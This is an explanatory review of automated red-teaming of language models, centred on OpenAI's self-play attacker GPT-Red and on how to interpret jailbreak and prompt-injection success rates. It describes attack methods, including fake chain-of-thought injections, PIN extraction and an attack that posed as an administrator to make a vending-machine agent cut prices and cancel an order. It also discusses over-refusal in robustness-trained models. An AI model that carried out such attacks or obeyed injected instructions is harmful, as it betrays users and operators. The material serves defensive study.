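OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct injection, a user tries to override instructions from someone with more authority, such as the app's developer. For example, the user might try to extract a PIN that the developer told the model never to reveal. In an indirect injection, the attack is in a web page, email or file that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. The attacker might want the model to leak private data or delete a directory.

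A short program can check many of these outcomes, such as whether the PIN appeared in the reply. That removes some, but not all, of the judge errors that affect jailbreak tests. In one task, the rules banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit ambiguities like this. OpenAI later tightened the grading in its direct-injection tests.

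GPT-Red can edit only what a realistic outsider might control, usually one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It sees the user's latest message and the content its attack will replace. It never has the defender's weights, but it can query the defender a limited number of times and sometimes gets back the full record of what the defender did, along with the output token probabilities.

Most training scenarios are ordinary tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as browsing, coding and handling email. The program pauses the task at some point and lets the attacker edit part of what the defender is about to read.

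### The self-play loop

One round of training goes as follows.

1. The program draws a task and chooses a defender.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and eventually submits a final version. The program discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and an invalid attack earns nothing.
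5. The program inserts the final attack into the task, and the defender continues from that point.
6. The program scores both sides.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

The drafting in step 3 makes the attacker stronger even without training. Wallace and colleagues gave a frozen model a fixed number of queries to a GPT-5 defender. The model broke more instructions when it could see the result of each query before writing the next attack than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red also learned to write programs that test many variations at once. In one case it found a secret PIN by narrowing down the possibilities with each query.

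The checks in step 4 stop the attacker from winning by changing things an outsider couldn't access. Jailbreak tasks have two more filters. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a translation or similar rewording, because the reply would give the attacker no new information. The other rejects prompts that don't look like a plausible conversation.

### Why the defender has to finish its task

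For indirect injections, the scoring rule amounts to this in simplified form:

$$r_{\text{attacker}}=v\,g,\qquad r_{\text{defender}}=(1-g)\,c$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the attack is valid, $g$ is 1 if the attacker reaches its goal, and $c$ is 1 if the defender completes the user's original task. Each is 0 otherwise.

Because of the factor $c$, a defender that resists the attack but abandons the job earns nothing. Otherwise, it could earn full marks by ignoring every email and web page, or by refusing to start. The attacker must also leave the job possible. For example, if it replaces an image the defender needs, the new image must contain the same facts and figures.

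R2D2's training had no such condition, which helps explain its over-refusal. GPT-Red's jailbreak tasks are closer to R2D2's in this respect. A rubric measures how close the defender's reply is to the most harmful answer possible, and the defender gets more reward the further its reply is from that answer. Wallace and colleagues want the defender to give a safe answer where it can and to refuse where it can't. But a flat refusal is also harmless, so the rubric alone does little to discourage over-refusal.

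### What self-play adds to training

Wallace and colleagues tested the method in smaller experiments on direct injections, with a small GPT-5 model as the defender. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new kind of attack and fell as the defender learned to resist that attack. The attacker began with simple attempts to override the instructions and later used more elaborate attacks, including "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's text as its own.

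They then compared defenders trained against three attackers: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust on separate tests. This suggests that the attacker's learning matters, and that letting a frozen attacker test its drafts doesn't replace it.

With self-play, later versions of the attacker were also better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so learning to beat the current defender hadn't made them forget how to beat previous ones. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did better than self-play attackers against that defender but worse against others, and they were more likely to settle on one style of attack.

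A smaller project had found similar results a year earlier. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a self-play method tested on models such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Self-play improved safety by a further 17.33% over training the defender against a fixed attacker. Self-play attackers also kept producing varied prompts, unlike attackers trained alone, whose prompts formed tight clusters.

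### One defender or many

Attacks can still lack variety when the defender is learning too. In preliminary runs with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues' attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, describes a similar problem. The team first trained an attacker alone, on single prompts and then on conversations, before alternating updates to the attacker and defender. The attacks were effective and transferred to other models, and the defenders became safer while remaining useful. But the attacker's prompts became less varied as training went on. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses the weighting rule from the first section. These results are compatible with Self-RedTeam's, because self-play can preserve more variety than training an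 attacker alone and still lose some.

OpenAI's remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders, especially ones highly robust to different kinds of attack. R2D2 and PAP-AT show why this could work, because they have opposite weaknesses. An attacker that might face either has to identify the model or learn both suffix optimisation and persuasion. Two equally robust models with the same weakness would add much less, since one attack would beat both.

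Wallace and colleagues tested this with an early version of GPT-Red, trained against nine defenders with fixed weights. They took the attacks that had succeeded against each defender and ran them against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, and Wallace and colleagues conclude that GPT-Red had learned to inspect each defender and tailor its attack.

The result also has a simpler possible explanation. The attacker tests its drafts on one defender and submits a version that works there. An attacker that tried random variations would also produce prompts that suited that defender better than the others. Running an untrained attacker through the same procedure could help distinguish the two explanations by showing whether its attacks transfer any better. Wallace and colleagues also don't measure how much variety the extra defenders added. Using varied defenders is easy and could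 plausibly help, but the published evidence for it is limited.

The transfer test is more directly useful for choosing test targets. A prompt that beats one robust model may well fail on another, so testers can't infer much about other targets from a success rate on one. This applies more to individual prompts than to attackers, which can write a new prompt for each target. IHO's attackers, for instance, transferred from one robust model to another.

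### How strong the attacker is

The full GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI keeps it for internal use, so outside researchers can't run it on other companies' models.

The main comparison between GPT-Red and human red-teamers uses scenarios from a public competition in late 2025. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), Dziemian reports that 464 red-teamers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. OpenAI built its own copy of the competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human competitors in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026).

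Part of that gap comes from GPT-Red's access to the target while it writes. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did better still, and that lead over GPT-5.5 with testing is the best measure of what its training added. The human competitors also had to hijack the model without the user noticing. If OpenAI's copy was less strict about this, the requirement would have lowered their score relative to GPT-Red's. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider.

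Another experiment suggests that training helps most on hard targets. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red broke harder ones.

GPT-Red also attacked a live system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation, then posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also achieved its two other goals, one of which was to cancel another customer's order.

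### GPT-5.6 as a target

GPT-5.6 wasn't one of the defenders in GPT-Red's own training. OpenAI finished GPT-Red first and then used it to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. Earlier versions of the attacker had done the same job for previous models. (The paper dates this practice from GPT-5.2 and the announcement from GPT-5.3.)

To test the result, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's indirect injections by how often each worked over repeated trials. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one set of tasks from each domain, such as web search, and all the agentic coding tasks. This is a harder test than a random split, which would put some of the strongest attacks in both training and testing.

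GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these held-out sets, and 89% in the best case. In the copy of the 2025 competition, where GPT-Red could write new attacks against GPT-5.6, the success rate was below 4%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports exact rates from an August update to OpenAI's results. They were 3.77% for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, so the smaller models were slightly harder to hijack. The last row of the table below comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which used attacks collected by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition.

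| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, per attempt | GPT-Red | 0.05 |
| Indirect injections, per attempt | GPT-Red | 3.77 |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | A specialised attacker | 4.1 |
| Held-out attacks, task sets and coding | Automated | 11 to under 50 |
| Attacks from the 2025 competition | People | 0 |
| 1,810 newer attacks, within 15 attempts | Gray Swan's 2026 competitions | 27.0 |

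The rates range from 0 to almost 50% for the same family of models. The figures in the fourth row are high partly because Wallace and colleagues chose attacks that had already proved strong. The zero for the 2025 competition is less impressive because the human attacks had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, at least three releases earlier. The rate was 27% when Gray Swan supplied newer attacks and counted a scenario as broken if any of 15 attempts succeeded.

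Resistance to fake chain-of-thought attacks rose the most, from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this class of attack, so OpenAI could train against it before many outsiders knew of it. This is a benefit of automated red-teaming, although another research group independently found the same attack at about the same time.

GPT-Red's contribution to GPT-5.6's overall improvement is harder to determine. Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which had robustness training but no attacks from a strong automated attacker. The two models differ in many other ways, and there is no version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The smaller self-play experiments control for these differences better, but they cover only direct injections.

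OpenAI acknowledges that a model can look safer simply by refusing more or doing less. It tested GPT-5.6's general abilities, ran purpose-built over-refusal tests, and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. It doesn't give refusal rates, so readers can't compare any loss of usefulness with that of R2D2 or MixAT. The requirement to finish the original task is a good reason to expect little loss on the injection tasks, but confirming this would take a measurement.

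### Jailbreaks improved later and then slipped

GPT-5.6's gains against prompt injection didn't carry over to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which attackers adapt over several turns of conversation, and the model counts as safe only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) reports no improvement over recent models for the version OpenAI released in ChatGPT a month later. OpenAI treats both results as rough indications because its grader makes mistakes, and many attempts give it more chances to make one.

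The lack of progress is consistent with GPT-Red's lighter training on jailbreaks, and with the results for R2D2 and CAT, where training on one kind of attack gave uneven protection against others. OpenAI relied more on filters around the model to stop jailbreaks, and used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first of these models to show clear progress against jailbreaks. OpenAI had worked more on making the model itself resist cyber abuse, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can favour the newer model. For example, attacker models including GPT-Red wrote the system card's fixed set of jailbreak prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score low.

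The Astra tests are more convincing because they included attackers that weren't used in training. One of these supplied half of the fixed prompts. The multi-turn attackers were also new, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from the ones used in training. Astra improved on earlier models on both the fixed prompts and the multi-turn attacks. It also refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and answered harmful ones more safely, so a general readiness to refuse doesn't seem to explain the gain.

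OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) reports regressions in jailbreak resistance for both GPT-6.2 models. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. That can stop a harmful answer, but it changes what the models are supposed to refuse, whereas adversarial training is meant to make a model keep refusing the same requests under attack. Mowshowitz judges that the change only partly fixed the problem.

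### Does the flywheel turn?

OpenAI calls its method a flywheel, in which a stronger attacker makes the next model more robust and that model gives the next attacker more to learn from. The self-play experiments and the steady fall of GPT-Red's success rate from one GPT release to the next are decent evidence that stronger attackers lead to more robust models. There is less evidence that training against robust models improves the attacker. Wallace and colleagues show that attackers improve during self-play, but they don't compare an attacker trained against robust models with one trained for equally long against weak models.

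A more basic problem is that GPT-Red and related models generate both the training data and much of the test data. A model could do well by learning to recognise GPT-Red's style, just as DAT may have learned to recognise LLaDA's. Splitting the attacks into weak and strong doesn't rule this out, because the same attacker generated both.

GPT-6 Astra's training continued the GPT-Red approach. In OpenAI's test of indirect injections, the success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold reduction. Gray Swan's attacks offer a partial check, since they come from outside OpenAI. On 1,810 of these attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. If those attempts were independent, the rates per attempt would be about 2.1% and 0.6%, about a 3.5-fold reduction.

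The improvement therefore holds outside OpenAI's tests, but it is much smaller there. Even the smaller figure may slightly overstate the effect of the training, because Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The two sets of attacks also differ in difficulty, so the comparison can't show exactly how much of the 18-fold reduction is specific to GPT-Red.

Strong resistance to prompt injection isn't unique to the company that built GPT-Red. Gray Swan launched an independent safety tracker in December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon. The rates for Anthropic's models were slightly higher, while the rate for an open model from Nvidia was 94.3%. These rates may not be comparable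 with Astra's 8.5%, which comes from a separate evaluation.

Shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-Red, Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, wrote that the leading companies' training seemed to make prompt injection much harder. He cited an email agent running on an Anthropic model that did not reveal its secret in 6,000 attempts by the public. He still advised against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

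Joint training may also slow down as the defender improves. In OpenAI's latest tests of direct injections, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts, so only about one in 10,000 succeeded. At that rate, an attacker would learn nothing from more than 99% of its batches, as the previous section's example showed. GPT-Red is partly protected against this because it can refine an attack over many queries, sometimes has access to the defender's token probabilities, and can train against older, weaker models alongside the newest one.

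## How to read an attack success rate against a robust model

So many papers have tested R2D2 that its scores show how far results for a single model can drift apart.

| Source of the test (ASR in %) | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 48.0 | 5.5 to 5.9 |
| Zou and colleagues | 59.9 | 7.8 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | 40 or 60 | 0 |
| *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* | 98 | 0 |
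| *MIXAT* | 7.5 | 0 |

The GCG scores agree better than they seem to. *MIXAT* used 40 requests. An attack with a true success rate of 5.9% would fail on all 40 about 9% of the time, and one with a true rate of 7.8% would do so about 4% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, GCG succeeds on one request in 40.

The PAIR scores conflict. At Zou and colleagues' rate of 59.9%, PAIR would break about 24 of 40 requests, but *MIXAT* recorded three. That gap is too large to come from chance in which requests were sampled.

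### Why the PAIR scores differ

The judge is an unlikely cause, because both papers used HarmBench's classifier. Zou and colleagues also checked its verdicts by hand, and that check would more likely remove successes than add them.

The mix of requests may explain part of the gap. Without any attack, R2D2 answers 1% of HarmBench's standard requests and 48% of its contextual ones, so it should answer about 17% of a set with two standard requests for every contextual one. Zou and colleagues measured 16.5% and *MIXAT* 7.5%, so *MIXAT*'s 40 requests may have included fewer contextual ones. But even if PAIR had succeeded on every contextual request in the larger set, it would still have needed to succeed on 40% of the standard ones to reach 59.9%.

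The best-supported explanation is that PAIR's search went badly in *MIXAT*'s run. PAIR's attacker samples its rewrites at random, and its success against the CAT model varied widely between runs. There is also direct evidence for R2D2. When *MIXAT* sent R2D2 the prompts that PAIR had written against the CAT model, they succeeded on 20% of requests, while the prompts PAIR wrote for R2D2 itself succeeded on only 7.5%. So prompts of this kind could break R2D2 on at least eight of the 40 requests. That is still far short of 59.9%, so a bad search probably isn't the full explanation.

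*MIXAT* also ran its models in a compressed 4-bit form, which tends to make them slightly more robust. PAIR succeeded on 65% of requests against one CAT model in 4-bit form and 75% against the same model at full precision. An effect of that size would help only a little here.

The chat template is a plausible cause of this gap, but nobody has tested whether it explains it. R2D2 is unusually sensitive to the template. Its MMLU score falls from 56.1% without the template to 47.8% with it, while the scores of undefended Zephyr and CAT hardly change. R2D2 might therefore be more compliant when tested without the template.

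The attacker's settings could matter too, because PAIR can be run in many ways. *MIXAT* used Mixtral as the attacker, with 20 parallel searches of three rounds each. The DAT paper (Hu and colleagues) used Gemma 3 12B, with one search of 20 rounds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used Vicuna 13B, with three searches of up to three rounds. The target therefore answers up to 60, 20 and 9 prompts per request, respectively, but all three results appear in tables as PAIR.

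MixAT with GCG had a worst-case ASR of 7.5% in its own paper's test on Zephyr, but 77% in the DAT paper's test on Llama 3. The different base model accounts for a little of the gap, and Inpainting, an attack the MixAT paper didn't use, accounts for nearly all the rest.

### Attempts add up

The formula behind Inpainting's high scores, $1-(1-p)^K$, gives the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$. If $p$ is 1%, this chance is 1% for one attempt, 70% for 120 and 98% for 400. Two papers can therefore correctly report 1% and 70% for the same attack on the same model if one counts a single attempt and the other counts 120.

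The formula overstates the share of requests broken when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the requests have a 2% chance of being broken per attempt and the other half can't be broken at all. The average is still 1% per attempt, but 120 attempts at each request would break only 46% of them, and no number of attempts would break more than half. Converting reliably between per-attempt and per-request rates therefore requires results for each request.

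Attempts in an adaptive attack are not independent, because each builds on the last, so the success rate can rise faster with more attempts than independence would predict. Two attacks with the same number of attempts can also use very different amounts of compute. GCG, for example, evaluates hundreds of candidate suffixes at each step, but a whole run may be counted as one attempt.

Nguyen and colleagues showed that repeating requests can by itself raise the attack success rate. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, unchanged and with no jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, their strictest judge found no successes. When it answered each request 100 times, the same judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the replies informally, put the figure at about 42%. The judge's two results are compatible. If every reply had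 a 0.7% chance of being harmful, about half of the requests would get at least one harmful reply in 100 tries, and a single round of 50 requests would still produce none 70% of the time.

The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, has a similar effect. *MIXAT* sampled ten replies per request from its robust Llama 3 model at different temperatures. The average success rate hardly changed, but the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten rose with the temperature. A test that always takes the model's most likely reply can't find these rare failures.

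The number of replies each attack is allowed can also change which attack ranks higher. On Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, with an attack that has the target rewrite the request until it complies. When DeepInception was allowed one reply and rewriting up to 25, rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When each was allowed at most five, DeepInception led 66% to 16%. The second test also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, which may have contributed to the reversal.

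One recommendation is to give plain requests as many attempts as the attack. Without that baseline, a researcher can mistake the effect of 100 attempts for the effect of a clever prompt.

### The judge's mistakes

A judge makes two kinds of mistake, and on a robust model false alarms do most of the damage. Let $a$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge catches and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate is

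$$\text{reported ASR}=t\,a+f\,(1-a)$$

If attacks on a model succeed 1% of the time, and the judge catches 95% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures, the reported rate is 0.95% plus 1.98%, or about 2.9%. Two thirds of those reported successes are false. On a weak model with a true rate of 80%, the same judge produces a reported rate of 76.4%, and only about 0.5% of the reported successes are false.

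Such a judge also hides improvements. If a new defence removed the last 1% of real successes, the reported rate would fall from 2.9% to 2.0%, so the defence would seem to have removed less than a third of the problem when it had removed all of it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that, in some cases, most of the successes their judge counted against LAT models may be false. By the same arithmetic, we should expect this problem with any very robust model.

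False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of failures, independently each time, would report a 70% success rate over 120 attempts against a model that never complied. An accurate judge would report the same rate if each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge on the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best of many replies.

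In practice, a judge's mistakes aren't independent, and this probably affects some defences more than others. DAT's Qwen model gives the same refusal almost every time, so a judge that classifies it correctly once will keep doing so. A circuit-breaker model that produces different gibberish each time gives the judge many more chances to make a mistake.

### What counts as success

Judges also disagree because they measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three models with three judges. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data. It ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when the judge checked replies against a list of refusal phrases, and last, with 2.7%, when the judge was a language model that checked whether the reply was useful. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies to this attack only translated the request back into English.

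Which judge is stricter varies. A classifier trained on human preferences found no successes for DeepInception on any model, while the language model judge reported a 37.3% success rate. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check any of the judges against human labels, so their results show that the judges disagree but not which one was right.

Their language-model judge followed the instructions of StrongREJECT, which the DAT paper also used. The judge decides whether the reply refuses ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

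$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $s$ and $c$ are the two ratings. Both papers count a score above 0.5 as a success. Two middling ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5 and fail, and one more point on either makes the reply a success. Small differences in a judge's generosity can therefore move many replies across the line, and the instructions tell the judge to choose the higher rating when it is unsure.

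*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* applied three measures to the same replies from seven ordinary open models, with 250 prompts per model. A language model labelled each reply harmful, partly harmful, refusing or confused. A simple rule counted a reply as a success unless it was very short or contained a stock refusal phrase.

| Model (ASR in %) | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | Refusal-phrase rule |
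|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62.0 | 8.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 | 1.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.2 | 1.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.0 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4 | 0.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2 | 1.6 | 16.8 |

If only fully harmful replies count, Llama 3.1 moves from the least robust model under the rule to the most robust, and Phi-4 moves from the most robust to the second least. But the "harmful only" differences rest on very few replies, since 0.4% is one reply and 2.8% is seven.

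Llama 3.1 scored badly under the phrase-matching rule partly because the rule's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals such as "I can't" when the model wrote them with curly ones. This mismatch alone accounts for at least 49 of the model's 250 replies, or about 20 percentage points. The rule made Llama 3.1 look much less safe than Llama 3, while the language-model judge found almost no difference.

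The judge's ratings are also open to doubt, because the judge, Phi-4, was one of the seven targets and a preliminary check by a person found much lower rates of harm. Obfuscation ranked first among the attacks at 62.3%, but only 7.1% of the replies to it were fully harmful.

The score also depends on how much of the reply the judge reads, so Mazeika and colleagues fixed that length in HarmBench. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a later study of three Anthropic models, examined a manual sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1. About a fifth of the replies opened with refusing, defensive or educational language and then supplied the harmful content anyway. A judge that read only the opening would miss these. A StrongREJECT judge might miss them too, because any reply it marks as a refusal scores zero, whatever follows.

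### A more careful judge

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this disagreement in *JailMeter*. They list seven well-known attack papers whose definitions of success include avoiding refusal phrases, violating a company's policy, answering the question and producing something harmful. They define success as the model understanding the request and answering it completely, as it would an ordinary question.

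The judge is a group of language-model agents. One agent splits the reply into pieces of meaning, and another picks out the pieces that bear on the original request. Two more score the selection for relevance and conciseness, and the selection step repeats until the combined score stops improving. A last agent then judges only the final selection. The aim is to stop role-play, disclaimers and other by-products of the jailbreak from misleading the judge.

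JailMeter agreed with human labels on 321 of 330 replies (97.27%). Huang and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by excluding replies with stock refusal phrases. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the whole process at lower cost.

JailMeter's 2.7% error rate is good, but the test didn't measure its accuracy on a robust model. Most replies from a robust model are refusals, which the test left out. All 330 replies came from GPT-4o mini, so they included none of the gibberish that circuit breakers produce. An error rate of 2.7% would also be too high to measure a true success rate of 1% if the errors were mostly false alarms. And because the definition of success requires a complete answer, a model with a low attack success rate could still give partial help that a capable attacker could use.

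### How many requests

A small test set leaves a lot of uncertainty even with a perfect judge. If an attack fails on all $n$ requests, the true success rate could still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. For the 40 requests that *MIXAT* used, the limit is about 7%. It is 3% for 100 requests and 1.2% for 240. MixAT's worst-case ASR on Zephyr, 6 requests in 40, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 29%.

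These ranges cover only the uncertainty from the choice of requests, and they assume that the requests are a fair sample of what the tester cares about. They don't include randomness in the attack's search, which changed PAIR's score on CAT by 37.5 points between runs on the same 40 requests. More attempts per request don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of requests, because even a thousand attempts on each of 40 requests give precise information only about those 40 and little about any others.

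Researchers use small sets of requests because attacks are slow. *MIXAT* estimates that running GCG on 240 requests would take six days on one A100 processor for each model. When it ran its faster attacks on 240 requests, the results were broadly similar to those on the smaller set, but PAIR's score on CAT was 20.8% instead of 42.5%.

### Robust or just unwilling?

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish it from a model that refuses only harmful requests.

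*MIXAT* shows how easily a developer can trade helpfulness on harmless requests for a lower attack success rate. Its robustness training adds a small set of weights, called an adapter, to the model. After training, the researchers multiplied these weights by factors from 0 to 1.5. Larger factors lowered the success rate of attacks on both CAT and MixAT, but above 1 the models also began to refuse too many harmless requests.

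A fairer comparison holds the refusal of harmless requests constant. Hu and colleagues did this for DAT by varying the strength of its training. Zou and colleagues did it when they compared circuit breakers with a probe, a small classifier that watches the model's activations and stops the reply if it detects harm. They set the probe's threshold so that both defences refused 6.2% of harmless requests from real chats. On Llama 3, attacks then succeeded 3.1% of the time on average against circuit breakers and 6.8% against the better of two probes. (The attackers didn't know about the probe, so even this comparison may flatter it.)

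XSTest can't reliably show whether circuit breakers make a model refuse more harmless requests, because its questions were in their training data. In the DAT paper's tests, the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 answered slightly more of these questions than the original model, but a model can learn to answer 250 specific questions without getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Developers who want to train on XSTest need to hold back some of its questions for testing, as Yu and colleagues did, or test on something else.

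Compliance scores also vary between papers. In *MIXAT*, the undefended Llama 3 8B answered 98.0% of XSTest questions and MixAT with GCG answered 47.6%. In the DAT paper, the scores were 66.0% and 45.6%. The robustness training therefore seems to lower compliance by about 50 points in one paper and 20 in the other. A robust model's compliance, like its attack success rate, has to be compared with an undefended model's score on the same test.

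A compliance score doesn't measure answer quality. *MIXAT*'s version of XSTest checks only for refusals, so a model could pass it by answering harmless questions with nonsense. Readers need a third figure, such as an MT-Bench score, to catch that.

### Attempts, requests and products

The combined TAP and PAP success rates in the first section, from the study of Anthropic models, are the number of confirmed jailbreaks divided by the number of attempts. Each request counts as two attempts, one with TAP and one with PAP. A whole TAP search counts as one attempt, even though it sends the target many prompts.

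The published totals don't give the exact share of requests an attacker could break by trying both TAP and PAP, but they do set limits. The share is at least TAP's own rate, which would be the case if PAP broke only requests that TAP also broke, and at most the sum of the two rates, which would be the case if the attacks never broke the same request.

| ASR in % | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
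|---|---|---|---|
| Per attempt, TAP and PAP combined | 5.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| Per request, broken by either attack | 8.5 to 11.5 | 5.0 to 5.4 | 8.8 to 16.4 |
| TAP, among attempts that got a reply | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| PAP, among attempts that got a reply | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

The difference between the success rate per attempt and the rate per request is larger for attacks with many variants. The study tried six kinds of fixed obfuscation on each request to Opus 4.8 and got 80 successes in 46,956 attempts, or 0.17%. If each success was on a different request, obfuscation worked on about 1% of the requests.

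The last two rows leave out attempts that got an empty reply. Fable 5 answered 56.1% of attempts and Opus 4.8 answered 91.0%. Among answered attempts, TAP does about equally well against both models, and *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* concludes that Fable 5 resists TAP better mostly because it answers less often. Fable 5 still resists PAP better after the adjustment. The two models answered different prompts, so their adjusted rates aren't directly comparable. The adjusted rates also exclude empty replies, which are real failures for the attacker.

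In this study too, the ranking depends partly on the judge. Five language models from different companies voted on each apparent success, and the study required four votes to count it. Under that rule, Fable 5.1 is less robust than Opus 4.8, but the order reverses if only one or two votes are required. Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule. The study also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so some of Fable 5.1's higher attack success rate may be due to a stronger attacker.

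The panel reviewed only the replies that a faster scorer had flagged. It could remove that scorer's false alarms but couldn't catch harmful replies it had missed, so the rates are probably too low in that respect.

None of these figures is the success rate against a finished product. The study didn't model system prompts, output filters or monitoring, and its author expects these to reduce real-world success further. Even a system prompt can have a large effect. In the seven-model study, a prompt reminding the model to refuse harmful requests lowered the success rate by 40 points on both models that received it, leaving 10% on Mistral 7B and 5% on Llama 3.1. (These figures come from 20 prompts per model and the faulty refusal-phrase rule, and the researchers didn't measure whether the reminder made the models refuse harmless requests.)

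Multiplying the model's attack success rate by the share of harmful replies that a filter misses estimates the success rate against both together, but only for attacks prepared without the filter. An attacker who sees the filter's refusals can adapt to both at once, as IHO did against circuit breakers with a detector. A low success rate against a product may be due entirely to its filters, in which case it is no evidence that the same model would resist attacks when people can download its weights.

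### High rates, low rates and rankings

If the judge is sound, a high success rate shows that the model has a weakness that an attacker with the stated access and budget can exploit. A few confirmed successes are enough to refute a claim that a defence can't be broken, almost regardless of the test set's size. But a high rate doesn't show that the model is worse than others. For example, the embedding-space attack that broke circuit breakers every time also broke every other model it was tried on. An attack can also reach a high success rate over hundreds of attempts even if the model refuses almost every prompt, which matters to a company that can cut off users who keep trying.

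A low rate shows only that this attack, run in this way, mostly failed, and the reason may be a weak attack rather than a robust model. In *MIXAT*, PAIR failed on requests where recycled prompts could jailbreak R2D2. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested models in multi-turn conversations, using a language model as the attacker. The attacker sometimes refused to write an attack, which left 3 of the 10 possible turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro without one. Gemini was jailbroken in one of five conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 in two, but Gemini's lower rate may be partly due to facing fewer attacks.

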